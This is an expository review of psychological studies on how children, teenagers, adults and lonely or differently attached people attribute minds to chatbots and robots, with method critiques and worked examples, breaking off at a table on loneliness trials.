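A child can think a machine has a mind without thinking it is alive. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, introduced 37 children aged six to ten to a text and image generator called SmartBot and a human teacher called Ms. Shelby. The children watched SmartBot write a story and make a picture of a dog, and later answered eight yes-or-no questions about each character. Ninety-five per cent said SmartBot was not alive, yet 49 per cent said it could think for itself and 51 per cent said it chose to do things. Only 22 per cent said it had feelings.

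The questions may not have worked very well, though. The children said yes to an average of only 54 per cent of the questions about Ms. Shelby's capacity for experience, which included whether she was alive and had feelings. A human should score close to 100 per cent. Some children may have misunderstood the questions, or decided that a character in a computer game isn't alive.

Younger children sometimes show the opposite pattern. In *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, five-year-olds tended to deny that a robot called Dash could think, feel or talk, but split about evenly on whether it was alive. Three-year-olds split about evenly on nearly everything, which could mean that half of them saw a mind in the robot or that all of them were guessing. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, showed videos of humanoid robots to 120 children aged three to five and found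 that a robot's mobility affected whether four-year-olds judged it to be alive. These results may not apply to text chatbots, which don't move.

The best evidence that such beliefs fade during childhood comes from Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*. They interviewed 127 children aged four to eleven about an Alexa voice assistant, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a small humanoid robot called Nao. Children watched a short clip of each machine, then answered questions such as whether it had feelings. Those who said yes then chose "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot", so scores ran from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

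Alexa averaged 1.06 and Roomba 0.66 for mental abilities such as thinking and knowing good from bad. These scores fell by 0.16 with each extra year of age, so a typical four-year-old would rate Alexa at about 1.6 and a typical eleven-year-old at about 0.5. Scores for experiences such as hunger, pain and fear fell slightly faster. Older children were also less likely to think that a machine could act against its programming. For example, when the researchers said that someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom and asked whether it could choose to do otherwise, the odds of a child saying yes fell by 37 per cent with each extra year of age.

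Langer and colleagues found no significant link with age, but their result doesn't contradict Flanagan and colleagues' finding. The Langer study tested far fewer children over a narrower range of ages, and its weak correlation was in the same direction.

The three-factor theory suggests that the decline happens because children learn how machines work. However, Flanagan and colleagues found that the amount of technology children had encountered made no significant difference to their answers. Perhaps using a device teaches a child little about how it works. Direct teaching may not be enough either. *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life* describes an experiment in which children still placed a robot between a human and a computer after researchers taught them that it lacked human psychological capacities.

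Children's moral concern for a machine does not reliably show whether they think it has a mind. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, children objected to hitting or shouting at Roomba about as much as at Nao, though they saw much less mind in Roomba. Duke University quotes two ten-year-olds who opposed shouting, one because it might damage the microphone sensors and the other because the robot would "actually feel really sad". Both would count as giving the same answer, though only the second child attributed a mind to the robot.

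### A chatbot with a face

Much of this research concerns robots and voice assistants that couldn't hold a real conversation. But *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 23 children aged five and six who made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4 and spoke aloud. Afterwards the children answered sets of five yes-or-no questions about Fluffo and about their parents. On average, they said yes to 4.4 of the five questions about Fluffo's knowledge, 4.0 about its perception and 3.6 about its emotions. For their parents, the averages were between 4.6 and 5.0 in every category.

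Some of the yes answers were reasonable. Fluffo did respond to speech, and a light came on when the system was listening. The researchers also introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, so a child who said that Fluffo could be happy may have been thinking of the red panda in the story, not the software.

Still, children credited Fluffo with emotions far more often than the children in Langer and colleagues' study credited SmartBot with feelings. Fluffo's audience was younger, but its face and backstory probably contributed to the difference. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that both non-human characters and human-like personas can encourage children to anthropomorphize a chatbot. An evaluator who tests a plain text version of a children's product will therefore probably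 underestimate how much children will attribute thoughts and feelings to the finished product.

Kim and colleagues also recorded brain activity. Children who credited Fluffo with more perception had more activity in a region associated with thinking about other minds when they talked to it alone, and less when a parent joined in. The session with the parent always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new, and only 18 children had usable recordings, so this is weak evidence that a parent's presence makes the chatbot easier for a child to deal with.

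### What children trust

Children don't trust something just because it seems to have a mind. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged six to nine pictures of robots that differed only in colour. They told the children that one robot could understand and remember things, another could feel happy, sad or loving, another could feel hunger and pain, and the last could do none of this. In the first of three studies, children wanted to learn from any of the robots with a mind more than from the one without.

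When children had to choose which robot to trust on factual matters, they preferred one that could think over one that had emotions, but they did not show this preference on social matters. They preferred the thinking robot over one with bodily sensations on both. Across the three studies of 287 children, differences in how they evaluated the robots emerged between the ages of seven and eight. The children's choices were fairly sensible, but they depended on an adult telling them exactly what each robot could do. A chatbot that seems both knowledgeable and caring gives a child no such basis for deciding when to trust it.

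Younger children also follow a robot's cues much as they follow a person's. In *Children's reliance on the non-verbal cues of a robot versus a human*, Verhagen, van den Berghe and colleagues (2019) had 60 Dutch children aged four to six play a game in which a speaker named one object while pointing at another. For example, the speaker asked for the "modi", an invented word, and pointed at a car. Children generally chose the object the speaker pointed at, whether the speaker was a robot or an adult. How human-like they found the robot affected only how much their reliance on pointing differed between new and familiar words. A measure of mind attribution would therefore have been little help in predicting whose cues the children would follow.

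Only 22 per cent of the children in Langer and colleagues' study said that SmartBot always gave correct information, which is reassuring, but children may not know when they are dealing with AI. Asked whether SmartBot or Ms. Shelby had produced a series of texts and pictures, they were right 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 59 per cent for adults. The children chose the human too often, even though the researchers had told them that half the items came from SmartBot.

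### Teenagers

If the decline that Flanagan and colleagues found continues after age eleven, teenagers should see less mind in machines than young children do. Kim and colleagues cite several studies of robots and voice assistants that support this. How teenagers compare with adults is less clear. The most direct comparison comes from *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* (Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues, 2026), a study of three Reddit forums for users of AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Adults anthropomorphized the chatbots more than teenagers did, contrary to the common assumption, and women did so more than men. Posts that expressed joy also tended to be more anthropomorphic, particularly among adults.

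The comparison depends on knowing who wrote each post, but Reddit doesn't verify its users' age or gender, so researchers generally have to rely on what users disclose or infer it from what they write. Teenagers who mention their age may differ from those who don't. Inference from writing style can be circular. If researchers use software that treats emotional language as a sign of a female author, they will find that women write more emotionally.

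A bigger problem is that people choose whether to post on these forums, and teenagers and adults may choose for different reasons. Imagine 1,000 teenagers and 1,000 adults who use companions, of whom 300 teenagers and 200 adults see a mind in them. Suppose one in ten teenagers posts, whatever they believe, so 30 of the 100 teenage posters see a mind. Suppose also that adults are more embarrassed about using companions and tend to post only if they are deeply involved, so that one in ten of those who see a mind posts, but only one in 40 of the rest. There would then be 20 adult posters who see a mind and 20 who don't. On the forum, 50 per cent of adults and 30 per cent of teenagers would see a mind in their companions, although among all users the figures are 20 per cent of adults and 30 per cent of teenagers.

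Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but people who post on forums about AI companions are an unusual group. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that users of these forums are younger and more often male than users of forums about human relationships, and that about 41 per cent of the forums' links to other Reddit communities go to mental health communities. Women who post there may therefore be even less typical of women in general than the men are of men.

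The gender difference may also reflect what people use chatbots for. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in how human-like they rated a chatbot after a short conversation. Among weekly users in Enock and Margetts' UK survey, men had 32 per cent lower odds than women of using chatbots for personal and emotional support, but 51 per cent higher odds of using them for role-play. Someone who writes fiction with a chatbot will probably describe it differently from someone who confides in it, whatever their gender.

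The Reddit study shows that some adults also anthropomorphize chatbots heavily, so a team testing a companion app can't assume that its adult users won't. But the study can't show that adults are generally more inclined than fifteen-year-olds to see a mind in a chatbot, and it doesn't measure whether either group would follow the chatbot's advice.

Chatbots can also harm teenagers who don't see a mind in them. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 Reddit posts by people who said they were aged 13 to 17, and compared their accounts of relying on AI companions with patterns of behavioural addiction. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports that some struggled to quit. People also struggle to quit video games, though few believe that the games have feelings. The posters were self-selected, so their posts show that the problem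 exists but not how common it is.

### Adults and older adults

In the ten-country study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that ratings of how human-like the chatbot seemed rose with age and then fell. Their model of the five-point ratings is a constant plus 0.058 times age, minus 0.0006 times age squared. If age is in years, ratings peak at about age 48 (0.058 / (2 × 0.0006)). Because the published coefficients are rounded, the model's peak could be from about 45 to 53.

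The curve is fairly shallow. Ratings on it are about half a point lower at age 20 than at 48, and about 0.3 points lower at 70. Middle-aged people, a group that hardly anyone worries about, therefore found the chatbot most human-like.

The study's model uses a squared term, which forces the curve to be symmetrical, so ratings that rose until 50 and then levelled off could produce similar coefficients. The study also compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't separate the effect of getting older from that of growing up in a different decade. Today's 20-year-olds may be unimpressed because of their age, or because they grew up with machines that talk, in which case they may still be unimpressed at 50.

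The UK survey shows that chatbot use can fall with age while trust rises. Among weekly users, each extra decade of age went with lower odds of using chatbots for each of the five purposes that Enock and Margetts asked about. The reductions ranged from 16 per cent for deep conversations to 26 per cent for emotional support, with practical tasks, planning and role-play in between. But in the full sample, each extra decade went with 12 to 14 per cent higher odds of trusting chatbots for information about elections, legal matters and health.

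Between the ages of 30 and 70, the odds of using a chatbot for emotional support fall by about 70 per cent, while the odds of trusting one on those three topics rise by roughly 60 per cent. If 60 per cent of 30-year-olds trusted chatbots on health, about 71 per cent of otherwise similar 70-year-olds would.

"Otherwise similar" includes similar chatbot use, because the model controlled for whether people used chatbots at least weekly. Regular users had three to four and a half times the odds of trusting chatbots, a far larger difference than a decade of age makes. If fewer older people are regular users, older people as a whole might trust chatbots no more than younger people do. An evaluator can therefore use the 12 to 14 per cent figure to compare a 70-year-old customer with a 30-year-old who uses the product about as often, but not to estimate how many 70-year-olds in the country trust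 chatbots.

The survey's online panel could also exaggerate the effect, because 75-year-olds who fill in web surveys are probably less typical of their age group than 25-year-olds who do. Older respondents were also less worried about the risks of chatbots, which may be a real difference between generations or another sign that the panel attracts older people who like technology. Neither this survey nor the ten-country study provides much evidence about people who would need help to complete an online questionnaire, such as those with dementia.

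The two surveys measured different things in different people, but together they suggest that older adults can be relatively unimpressed by a chatbot's human qualities and still trust its answer to a legal question. This evidence doesn't support the idea that they trust chatbots because they see them as friends. They may instead see them as reference works. An evaluator who used a human-likeness scale to screen for risk would miss older adults who trust a chatbot for this reason.

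### Susceptibility, exposure and severity

A group's risk depends on how readily its members see a mind in a chatbot, on their exposure (how many of them use chatbots, and how much), and on severity (how bad the result is when something goes wrong).

Suppose a companion app has 50,000 teenage users and 2,000 users over 70, and 5 per cent of the teenagers and 15 per cent of the older users come to believe that it has feelings. The older users are three times as susceptible, but only 300 of them are believers, compared with 2,500 teenagers. If the likely harm is lost sleep, the teenagers should probably come first. If the likely harm is that believers give the app their savings when it asks for money, the 300 older believers could easily lose more than the 2,500 teenagers, most of whom have no savings.

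Young children seem to be the most susceptible group in these studies, but their exposure to AI is hard to measure. Only two of the 23 children in Kim and colleagues' study had used an AI chatbot, although 21 had used a smart speaker. Every parent in Langer and colleagues' study said their child had never used generative AI, yet the children often mentioned "AI-generated" pictures unprompted, so parents may underreport exposure. How serious a mistake is depends partly on whether an adult is there to correct it, because a six-year-old can't easily check an answer.

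Exposure is the clearest concern for teenagers. Drexel University cites an estimate that more than half of US teenagers regularly use companion chatbots. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27 per cent of adult internet users in the US had used AI for companionship at least once in the previous six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the teenage estimate is higher even though it counts only regular use.

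Older adults have less exposure to AI, at least in the UK survey, but they often have more at stake when it gives a wrong answer. For example, a 75-year-old who takes five medicines can be badly hurt by wrong advice about combining them.

Age is also a weak predictor of how any one user will judge an AI. The children who talked to Fluffo were all five or six, but their scores for its emotions ranged from zero to the maximum of five. Among adults in the ten-country study, the half-point difference between ages 20 and 48 is less than half the standard deviation of the ratings, so many 20-year-olds found the chatbot more human-like than the average 48-year-old did. Age bands are still worth reporting, because a test that leaves out an age group can miss a problem. For example, a team that tests a health chatbot only on volunteers in their twenties will have chosen the adults who, according to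 the UK figures, are least likely to trust what the chatbot tells them.

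## Cognitive style and knowledge of AI

Differences in thinking style and knowledge of AI could explain why two people of the same age see very different amounts of mind in the same chatbot. According to the three-factor theory, people who like to think hard or who understand the technology should see less of a mind in it. The evidence on thinking style is weak and partly contradicts the theory. The evidence on knowledge of AI supports it better, although one study found that people who knew more were more open to the idea that a chatbot is conscious.

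### What the theory predicts

Psychologists measure need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". A preference for analytic over intuitive thinking is the tendency to check a first answer rather than go with it. The two traits are slightly different, since someone who loves puzzles can still rely on intuition when judging people. People high in either trait should attribute less of a mind to AI, because they are more likely to correct a first impression.

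People with a high need for closure, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity, should be more likely to attribute a mind to AI, as should people who want to predict and control their surroundings. The prediction about control is less secure than it looks, because someone who badly wants to control a machine could learn how it works instead of attributing a mind to it.

### Tests of thinking style

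Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, tested several of these predictions on 353 French speakers with an average age of 22. Participants saw sets of three photographs of a humanoid robot doing everyday things. Each set came with two descriptions, one mechanical and one that credited the robot with mental states, and participants moved a slider on a scale of 0 to 100 towards the description they found more plausible.

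As the theory predicts, people with a higher need for closure leaned more towards the mental descriptions. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25 for all five parts of the trait, which include a need for predictability and discomfort with ambiguity. But people with a higher need for cognition did too, with correlations of 0.22 for scenes where the robot was with a person and 0.26 for scenes where it was alone. This is the opposite of the prediction in the paper's introduction, though the results section describes it as support for the hypothesis. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking also enjoy working out a story for the photographs.

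These effects are small. A one standard deviation difference in need for cognition was associated with a difference of 5 or 6 points on the slider. The average score was 51 for scenes with a person and 31 for scenes without one, so the choice of scene mattered much more than the trait.

The most relevant study of language models is by Martina Mara and colleagues, who showed people excerpts from realistic conversations with LaMDA, a Google model. According to *Beyond Disposition*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, neither need for cognition nor the related trait need for structure predicted how human-like people found LaMDA. With 307 lay participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.16, so it would probably have detected effects as large as those in the robot study.

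General ability doesn't seem to help either, though the evidence is poor. Among the 128 psychology students whom Pomareda and colleagues tested, scores on the IDAQ, the trait questionnaire, correlated 0.00 with verbal ability and 0.03 with openness to experience. But the verbal test had a reliability of only 0.33, so a true correlation of 0.3 would have shown up as about 0.16, which isn't statistically significant in a sample of that size.

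None of these studies measured analytic thinking directly. The closest measure was need for cognition, which had a positive effect in one study and no effect in another.

### When the same cue has opposite effects

Thinking style may be a poor predictor partly because people disagree about what counts as a sign of a mind. In *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 123 South Korean adults to read 99 passages by Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and rate from 1 to 5 how conscious each one seemed. Three researchers had scored every passage on eight cues: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, expression of the AI's own emotions, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and expression of a distinct point of view.

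For each participant, the researchers then fitted an equation of this form:

rating = constant + (weight 1 × self-reflection) + … + (weight 8 × distinct point of view)

A positive weight means that the participant rated passages with more of that cue as more conscious, with the other cues held constant. The equation predicted the ratings significantly better than chance for 82 people. The other 41 may have rated at random or responded to something outside the eight cues. They may also include firm sceptics, because if somebody gives every passage a 1, there is no variation in the ratings to predict.

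Self-reflection significantly raised the ratings given by 39 of the 82 people, and emotional expression did so for 35. Knowledge was the main cue that lowered ratings, also for 39 people. Empathy made little difference, so "That must have been hard for you" seems to suggest consciousness less than "I felt sad when I read that" does. Even the most influential cues had a significant effect on fewer than half of these people.

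The researchers sorted the 82 participants into seven groups by how much weight they gave each cue. One group saw less consciousness in fluent passages, and another saw more. The other five groups each responded mainly to one cue: knowledge (which lowered that group's ratings), unexpectedness, self-reflection, a distinct point of view, or emotional expression.

A small invented example shows why an average would hide the disagreement about fluency.

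| Reader | Plain passage | Fluent passage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Joon | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Fluency changed both readers' ratings by half the length of the scale, but a team that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it doesn't matter. If 60 per cent of users were like Mina and 40 per cent like Joon, the average change would be +0.4, and fluency would look like a weak cue for everyone rather than a strong cue that affects people in opposite directions. Making the chatbot plainer would lower Mina's rating and raise Joon's.

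The evidence for the seven groups is weaker than the evidence for the general point. The groups average only 12 people each, and the cues overlap. Kang and colleagues accepted any cue with a variance inflation factor below 10, a lenient limit that allows the other seven cues to account for almost 90 per cent of a cue's variation. When cues overlap that much, chance can flip the sign of a weight. The rule for scoring the passages also called for the researchers to reach consensus when their scores differed by more than 4 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

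In a follow-up, Kang and Kim (2026, *AI models as consciousness attributors*) left out one person at a time, and the procedure still put 79 of the 82 people in their original group. The sorting is therefore stable within the sample, but new participants might form different groups.

Kang and Kim also had nine language models rate the same passages 30 times each. Of the 270 sets of ratings, 268 matched the group that responds most to self-reflection. An evaluator who uses language models to judge how conscious a chatbot seems may therefore get the opinion of only one kind of reader, no matter how many models she uses.

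### Knowledge of AI

Mara and colleagues also tested 130 AI experts. Human-IST's *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026), an announcement by a co-author's institute, reports that among both lay people and experts, those who knew more about AI anthropomorphized the model less. OwnYourAI gives average anthropomorphism scores of 3.14 for lay people and 2.72 for experts. However, expertise does not always prevent anthropomorphism. Blake Lemoine was an engineer at Google when he became convinced in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient.

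In *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. They measured literacy as objective knowledge of AI and found this pattern in cross-country data and six further studies, although most people they surveyed expected the opposite. They think this is because people who know little about AI find it magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. They also report that the link depends on the task, which fits this explanation, since writing a love poem might inspire awe but sorting a spreadsheet probably wouldn't.

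This is only indirect support for Mara and colleagues' result, because people can find a technology magical without seeing a mind in it. The two studies' findings about use also seem to conflict. In the LaMDA study, experts were more willing than lay people to use the model, with average scores of 4.10 and 3.26. People who work with AI probably have professional reasons, unrelated to awe, to try a new model.

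The Korean study is harder to reconcile with the theory. After rating the passages, participants judged how likely it was that the AI had subjective consciousness. Those who knew more about language models rated this as more likely, with a correlation of 0.34.

The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. A well-informed person may find a particular conversation less human-like and still think that nobody can rule out machine consciousness, perhaps because she has read that some researchers take it seriously. She would score low in Mara and colleagues' study and high in Kang and colleagues'. Another possibility is that the Korean knowledge score partly measured enthusiasm for the technology, since it covered how to use language models as well as how they work.

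### Experience with chatbots

People who use a chatbot every day learn what it is good at, but not necessarily how it works. In the Korean study, people who used chatbots more often thought AI consciousness more likely, with a correlation of 0.31. Colombatto and Fleming found the same pattern in the United States, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no such link between chatbot use and human-likeness ratings.

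Using chatbots may lead people to see minds in them, since frequent users have more chances to come across a reply that seems thoughtful. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who feel that somebody is listening have more reason to come back. Human-IST reports that lay people who anthropomorphized LaMDA more were also more inclined to use it, which fits the second explanation, while experts who anthropomorphized it more tended to feel uncomfortable.

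Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 30 of them see a mind in it. If 20 of those 30 become regular users, but only 28 of the other 70 do, then 42 per cent of regular users will see a mind in it, compared with 19 per cent of everyone else. A survey would find a strong link between regular use and seeing a mind in the chatbot, even though nobody's view had changed.

A third factor, such as an interest in technology, could also increase both use and openness to AI consciousness. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), simulated users attributed slightly more mind to an assistant both when their instructions gave them little experience of AI and when they gave them a lot, so simulations don't settle the matter. The best test would be to take people who rarely use chatbots, randomly assign half of them to use one for a few months, and measure mind attribution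 in both groups before and after.

### Does an explanation change the judgment?

If knowledge itself makes people see less of a mind in a chatbot, then teaching them how it works should have that effect. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiments is a fair test of a short lesson, because it explained how language models generate text. Its viewers attributed about as much mental capacity to the models as people who had watched no video. Their ratings of cognitive abilities such as reasoning were well above the bottom of the scale, so the video could have lowered them.

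Watching a video did make people more confident in their judgments of the models' capacities. Viewers of the three videos averaged 4.95 for confidence, compared with 4.47 for people who watched none. A short explanation may therefore make people more confident in their judgments without changing them.

People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 compared with 4.48) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. The video therefore seems to have made AI more appealing, although Tully and colleagues suggest that demystifying AI could make it less so. Viewers also relied less on self-contradictory answers, so an explanation can be worth giving even if it doesn't change how much of a mind people see in AI.

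Technical wording alone also seems to have little effect on how people judge a chatbot. In *Just like a Human?*, Plagge and Jucks gave university students descriptions of a chatbot in either technical or human-like language. The choice of language did not significantly change how warm or benevolent the chatbot seemed, but describing it as kind did.

A short video can teach only a little, and a course lasting several months might work better. But knowledge may not be the cause of the difference between experts and other people. People who are sceptical about machine minds may be more likely to study AI, in which case teaching everyone else wouldn't make them judge AI as the experts do. A company that relies on an "about this AI" page to stop users from seeing a mind in its product should test whether the page does so.

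### Which traits are worth measuring

Need for cognition and need for closure aren't worth measuring in most evaluations. The short versions that Spatola and colleagues used have 21 questions in total. Even at their highest correlation for need for cognition, 0.26, a person in the top half for that trait would have about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half for mind attribution, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated, assuming both are roughly normally distributed. An evaluator also couldn't be sure that the next study would find an effect in the same direction.

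Knowledge and frequency of use aren't much better at predicting what an individual will think. The Korean correlation of 0.34 would raise the 58 per cent to about 61. But a few questions are enough to measure both, and the answers can reveal that a sample is badly unrepresentative. Mara and colleagues' results suggest, for example, that a company testing a companion app on its own engineers will underestimate how human-like the app seems to customers.

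A short quiz is the best way to measure knowledge of AI, since people who rate their own knowledge may just be reporting how much they like AI. One question could be whether a chatbot looks up stored answers or generates new text. Frequency of use needs a separate question, because it can be related to mind attribution in the opposite direction from knowledge. Neither knowledge nor frequent use is a good reason to exempt anyone from a safeguard.

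To find out which features of a chatbot make it seem conscious, an evaluator should have each participant rate many passages and calculate each feature's effect separately for each person, as Kang and colleagues did. They used 99 passages, which is a lot for a volunteer, but a team studying only two or three features can use fewer. Alongside each feature's average effect, the team should report how many people's ratings it raised and how many it lowered.

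## Loneliness and attachment

The three-factor theory predicts that lonely people will see more of a mind in machines than other people. A separate claim is that using a chatbot affects lonely people differently from others. A lonely person could see nothing human in a companion app and still stop calling friends because of it, so evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other. The claim about seeing minds rests largely on a famous 2008 paper whose result has not held up well. The claim about effects is plausible, but few studies have tested it directly.

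### The 2008 studies

In the first of three studies in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008), people answered three questions about their loneliness, then rated gadgets on humanlike traits such as free will. One gadget used in this research is an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper. Lonelier people rated the gadgets as more humanlike.

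In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers made some participants feel lonely, for example by telling them they were the type to end up alone. Loneliness strengthened belief in supernatural beings in Study 2 and made people see pets as more humanlike in Study 3. Further results suggested that bad moods in general don't have these effects.

The two experiments are better evidence about cause than Study 1, because the researchers decided who would feel lonely. But neither experiment involved a machine, and later papers sometimes overlook this. For example, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) says that people told they would end up alone ascribed more mind to "AI agents".

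Only Study 1 involved technology, and it had just 20 participants, according to a reviewer's comment in the peer-review record *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (Chambers, 2022). With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation was weak, any statistically significant estimate would have been too large.

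Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, repeated the test with 178 people and again found a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. In a sample of that size, a correlation as small as 0.15 is statistically significant. They also found that people anthropomorphized less after being reminded of a close, supportive relationship, which suggests that the need for company is a cause of anthropomorphism.

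### The registered replication

The largest test is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved its hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before the researchers collected any data. The journal commits to accepting such a paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. They therefore don't need a positive result to get published, and can't quietly change the analysis after seeing the data.

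The review of this plan shows how the format works. The researchers intended to study belief in free will as well as loneliness, and one item on their anthropomorphism scale was about whether a thing has free will. A reviewer pointed out that people who believe strongly in free will might rate almost anything highly on that item, and asked for an extra analysis without it. Nobody knew at that point which analysis would look better, since none of the data existed when the plan was accepted, as Chambers (2024) confirms in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*.

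*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) then reported a survey of 885 people in the United States. It measured chronic loneliness, anthropomorphism of gadgets and pets, and belief in supernatural beings, and found weak-to-no support for the original link. A sample of 885 has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09, so if these measures are valid, the link is very weak or absent.

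The measures may not have worked well, though. Many people gave the lowest possible answers, a floor effect. The different measures of anthropomorphism also correlated only weakly with each other, although researchers had thought they reflected the same tendency. The original paper didn't report the average gadget score, so nobody can tell whether the scores were lower than in 2008.

Despite the low scores, the scale did detect that people who thought they had less control over the gadgets anthropomorphized them more, as the three-factor theory predicts. It should therefore have been able to detect a reasonably strong link with loneliness too.

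Another objection is that the replication used the same gadgets as the 2008 study, which may no longer impress anyone. The reviewer, John Protzko, called this objection a trap. When replicators find nothing, critics can say that the materials are out of date if they were kept, or that the study isn't a replication if they were updated. The researchers' response, *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, accepts that either criticism can be legitimate, but argues that both are too easy to make once the result is known. The researchers would rather compare old and new materials across many studies.

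That is a good defence of the replicators, but it doesn't help people testing chatbots, because a runaway alarm clock was a poor stand-in for a chatbot even when the clock was new. The replication is a good reason to stop citing the 2008 paper as proof that lonely people see more of a mind in AI, but only studies of chatbots can show whether they do.

### Being lonely and wanting company

Guingrich and Graziano tested this with Replika, a companion chatbot. Before participants knew which activity they would get, they completed a 20-item loneliness scale with statements such as "I lack companionship". They also rated three statements about what they wanted at that moment, such as "I want or need company right now". The 78 people who used Replika and finished the study rated its mind and human-likeness after one, two and three weeks.

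These ratings had almost no correlation with loneliness (0.03) but a correlation of 0.40 with the wish for company. With 78 people in the study, the true correlation with loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25, which rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

A person can score high on one scale and low on the other because loneliness doesn't always make people seek company. Someone who has been lonely for years may distrust people and have stopped seeking them out. Someone with plenty of friends may want to talk to somebody tonight because those friends are all asleep. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that earlier experiments may have induced something closer to this wish for company than to loneliness.

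People's existing beliefs and attitudes about AI also predicted their ratings. Guingrich and Graziano used a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, and it kept six of 29: the wish for company and five that concerned these beliefs and attitudes. A less strict method explained 75 per cent of the variation in ratings, but it used 20 predictors for 78 people, so much of that fit could be chance.

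Experiments in China are harder to reconcile with the idea that people see minds in machines to make up for a lack of company. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies by Jianning Dang and Li Liu. The first split 299 adults into three groups. One thought about times they had felt connected to others, one thought about times they had felt disconnected, and one was a control group. They all then watched a man knock over a robot and rated its capacity for thought, pain and free will. The connected group saw more of a mind in the robot than the other two groups, whose ratings were similar.

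The results of the second study, with 200 adults, fitted the explanation that feeling connected makes people more interested in dealing with robots, and that this interest leads them to see robots as more human. The third study manipulated people's interest by giving them false feedback about it, and found the same effect on ratings.

This conflicts with Bartz and colleagues' finding that a reminder of a close relationship reduces anthropomorphism. The country, the machines or the exact reminder could explain the difference. Perhaps thinking of one supportive person satisfies the wish for company, while remembering a time of feeling accepted makes people more sociable in general. Dang and Liu's participants also never interacted with a robot, so their ratings may be a poor guide to what happens after a week of conversation. But the results fit Guingrich and Graziano's in that people who want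 to interact see more of a mind, whether or not they are lonely.

### Attachment style

Attachment style is a person's usual way of handling closeness. People with an anxious style want a lot of closeness, fear abandonment and watch for signs of rejection. People with an avoidant style are uncomfortable with closeness and keep their distance. People with a secure style are comfortable being close to others. If a friend takes a day to answer a message, an anxious person may send several more, while an avoidant person may be relieved.

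Bartz and colleagues found that attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. They see this as a sign that people who anthropomorphize are actively looking for someone to connect with. Their study was about gadgets, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but it is consistent with Guingrich and Graziano's finding about the wish for company.

However, Gillath and colleagues found in 2021 that people with an anxious attachment style trust AI less. An anxious user might well feel that a chatbot has a mind and worry that it will let them down. A team that used mind attribution to predict who will follow a chatbot's advice could therefore predict that anxious users are more likely to follow it when they are actually less likely to.

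Some people with an avoidant attachment style get close to chatbots, though they might seem unlikely to. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active users of AI companions about their intimacy with them, meaning how much they shared feelings and felt that the companion responded to them. Among avoidant users, lonelier people reported more intimacy. The same was true of ambivalent users, who alternate between wanting closeness and withdrawing from it. Among secure users, lonelier people reported less intimacy, and the results for anxious users were mixed.

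One explanation is that avoidant people can be close to a chatbot on their own terms, since it makes no demands and they can close the app. The survey can't confirm this, because it measured everything at one time, and intimacy with an AI might also change how lonely people feel. The sample also didn't include people who tried a companion and disliked it. But if the pattern is real, an average across attachment styles could hide it.

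### What happens to people who use chatbots

The best evidence on whether chatbots make people more or less lonely comes from studies that follow the same people over time. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a randomized trial of ChatGPT (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Folk and Dunn surveyed people every four months without telling them how to use chatbots (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026).

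| Study | Participants | Duration | What the researchers assigned | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of topic | No significant effect of either |
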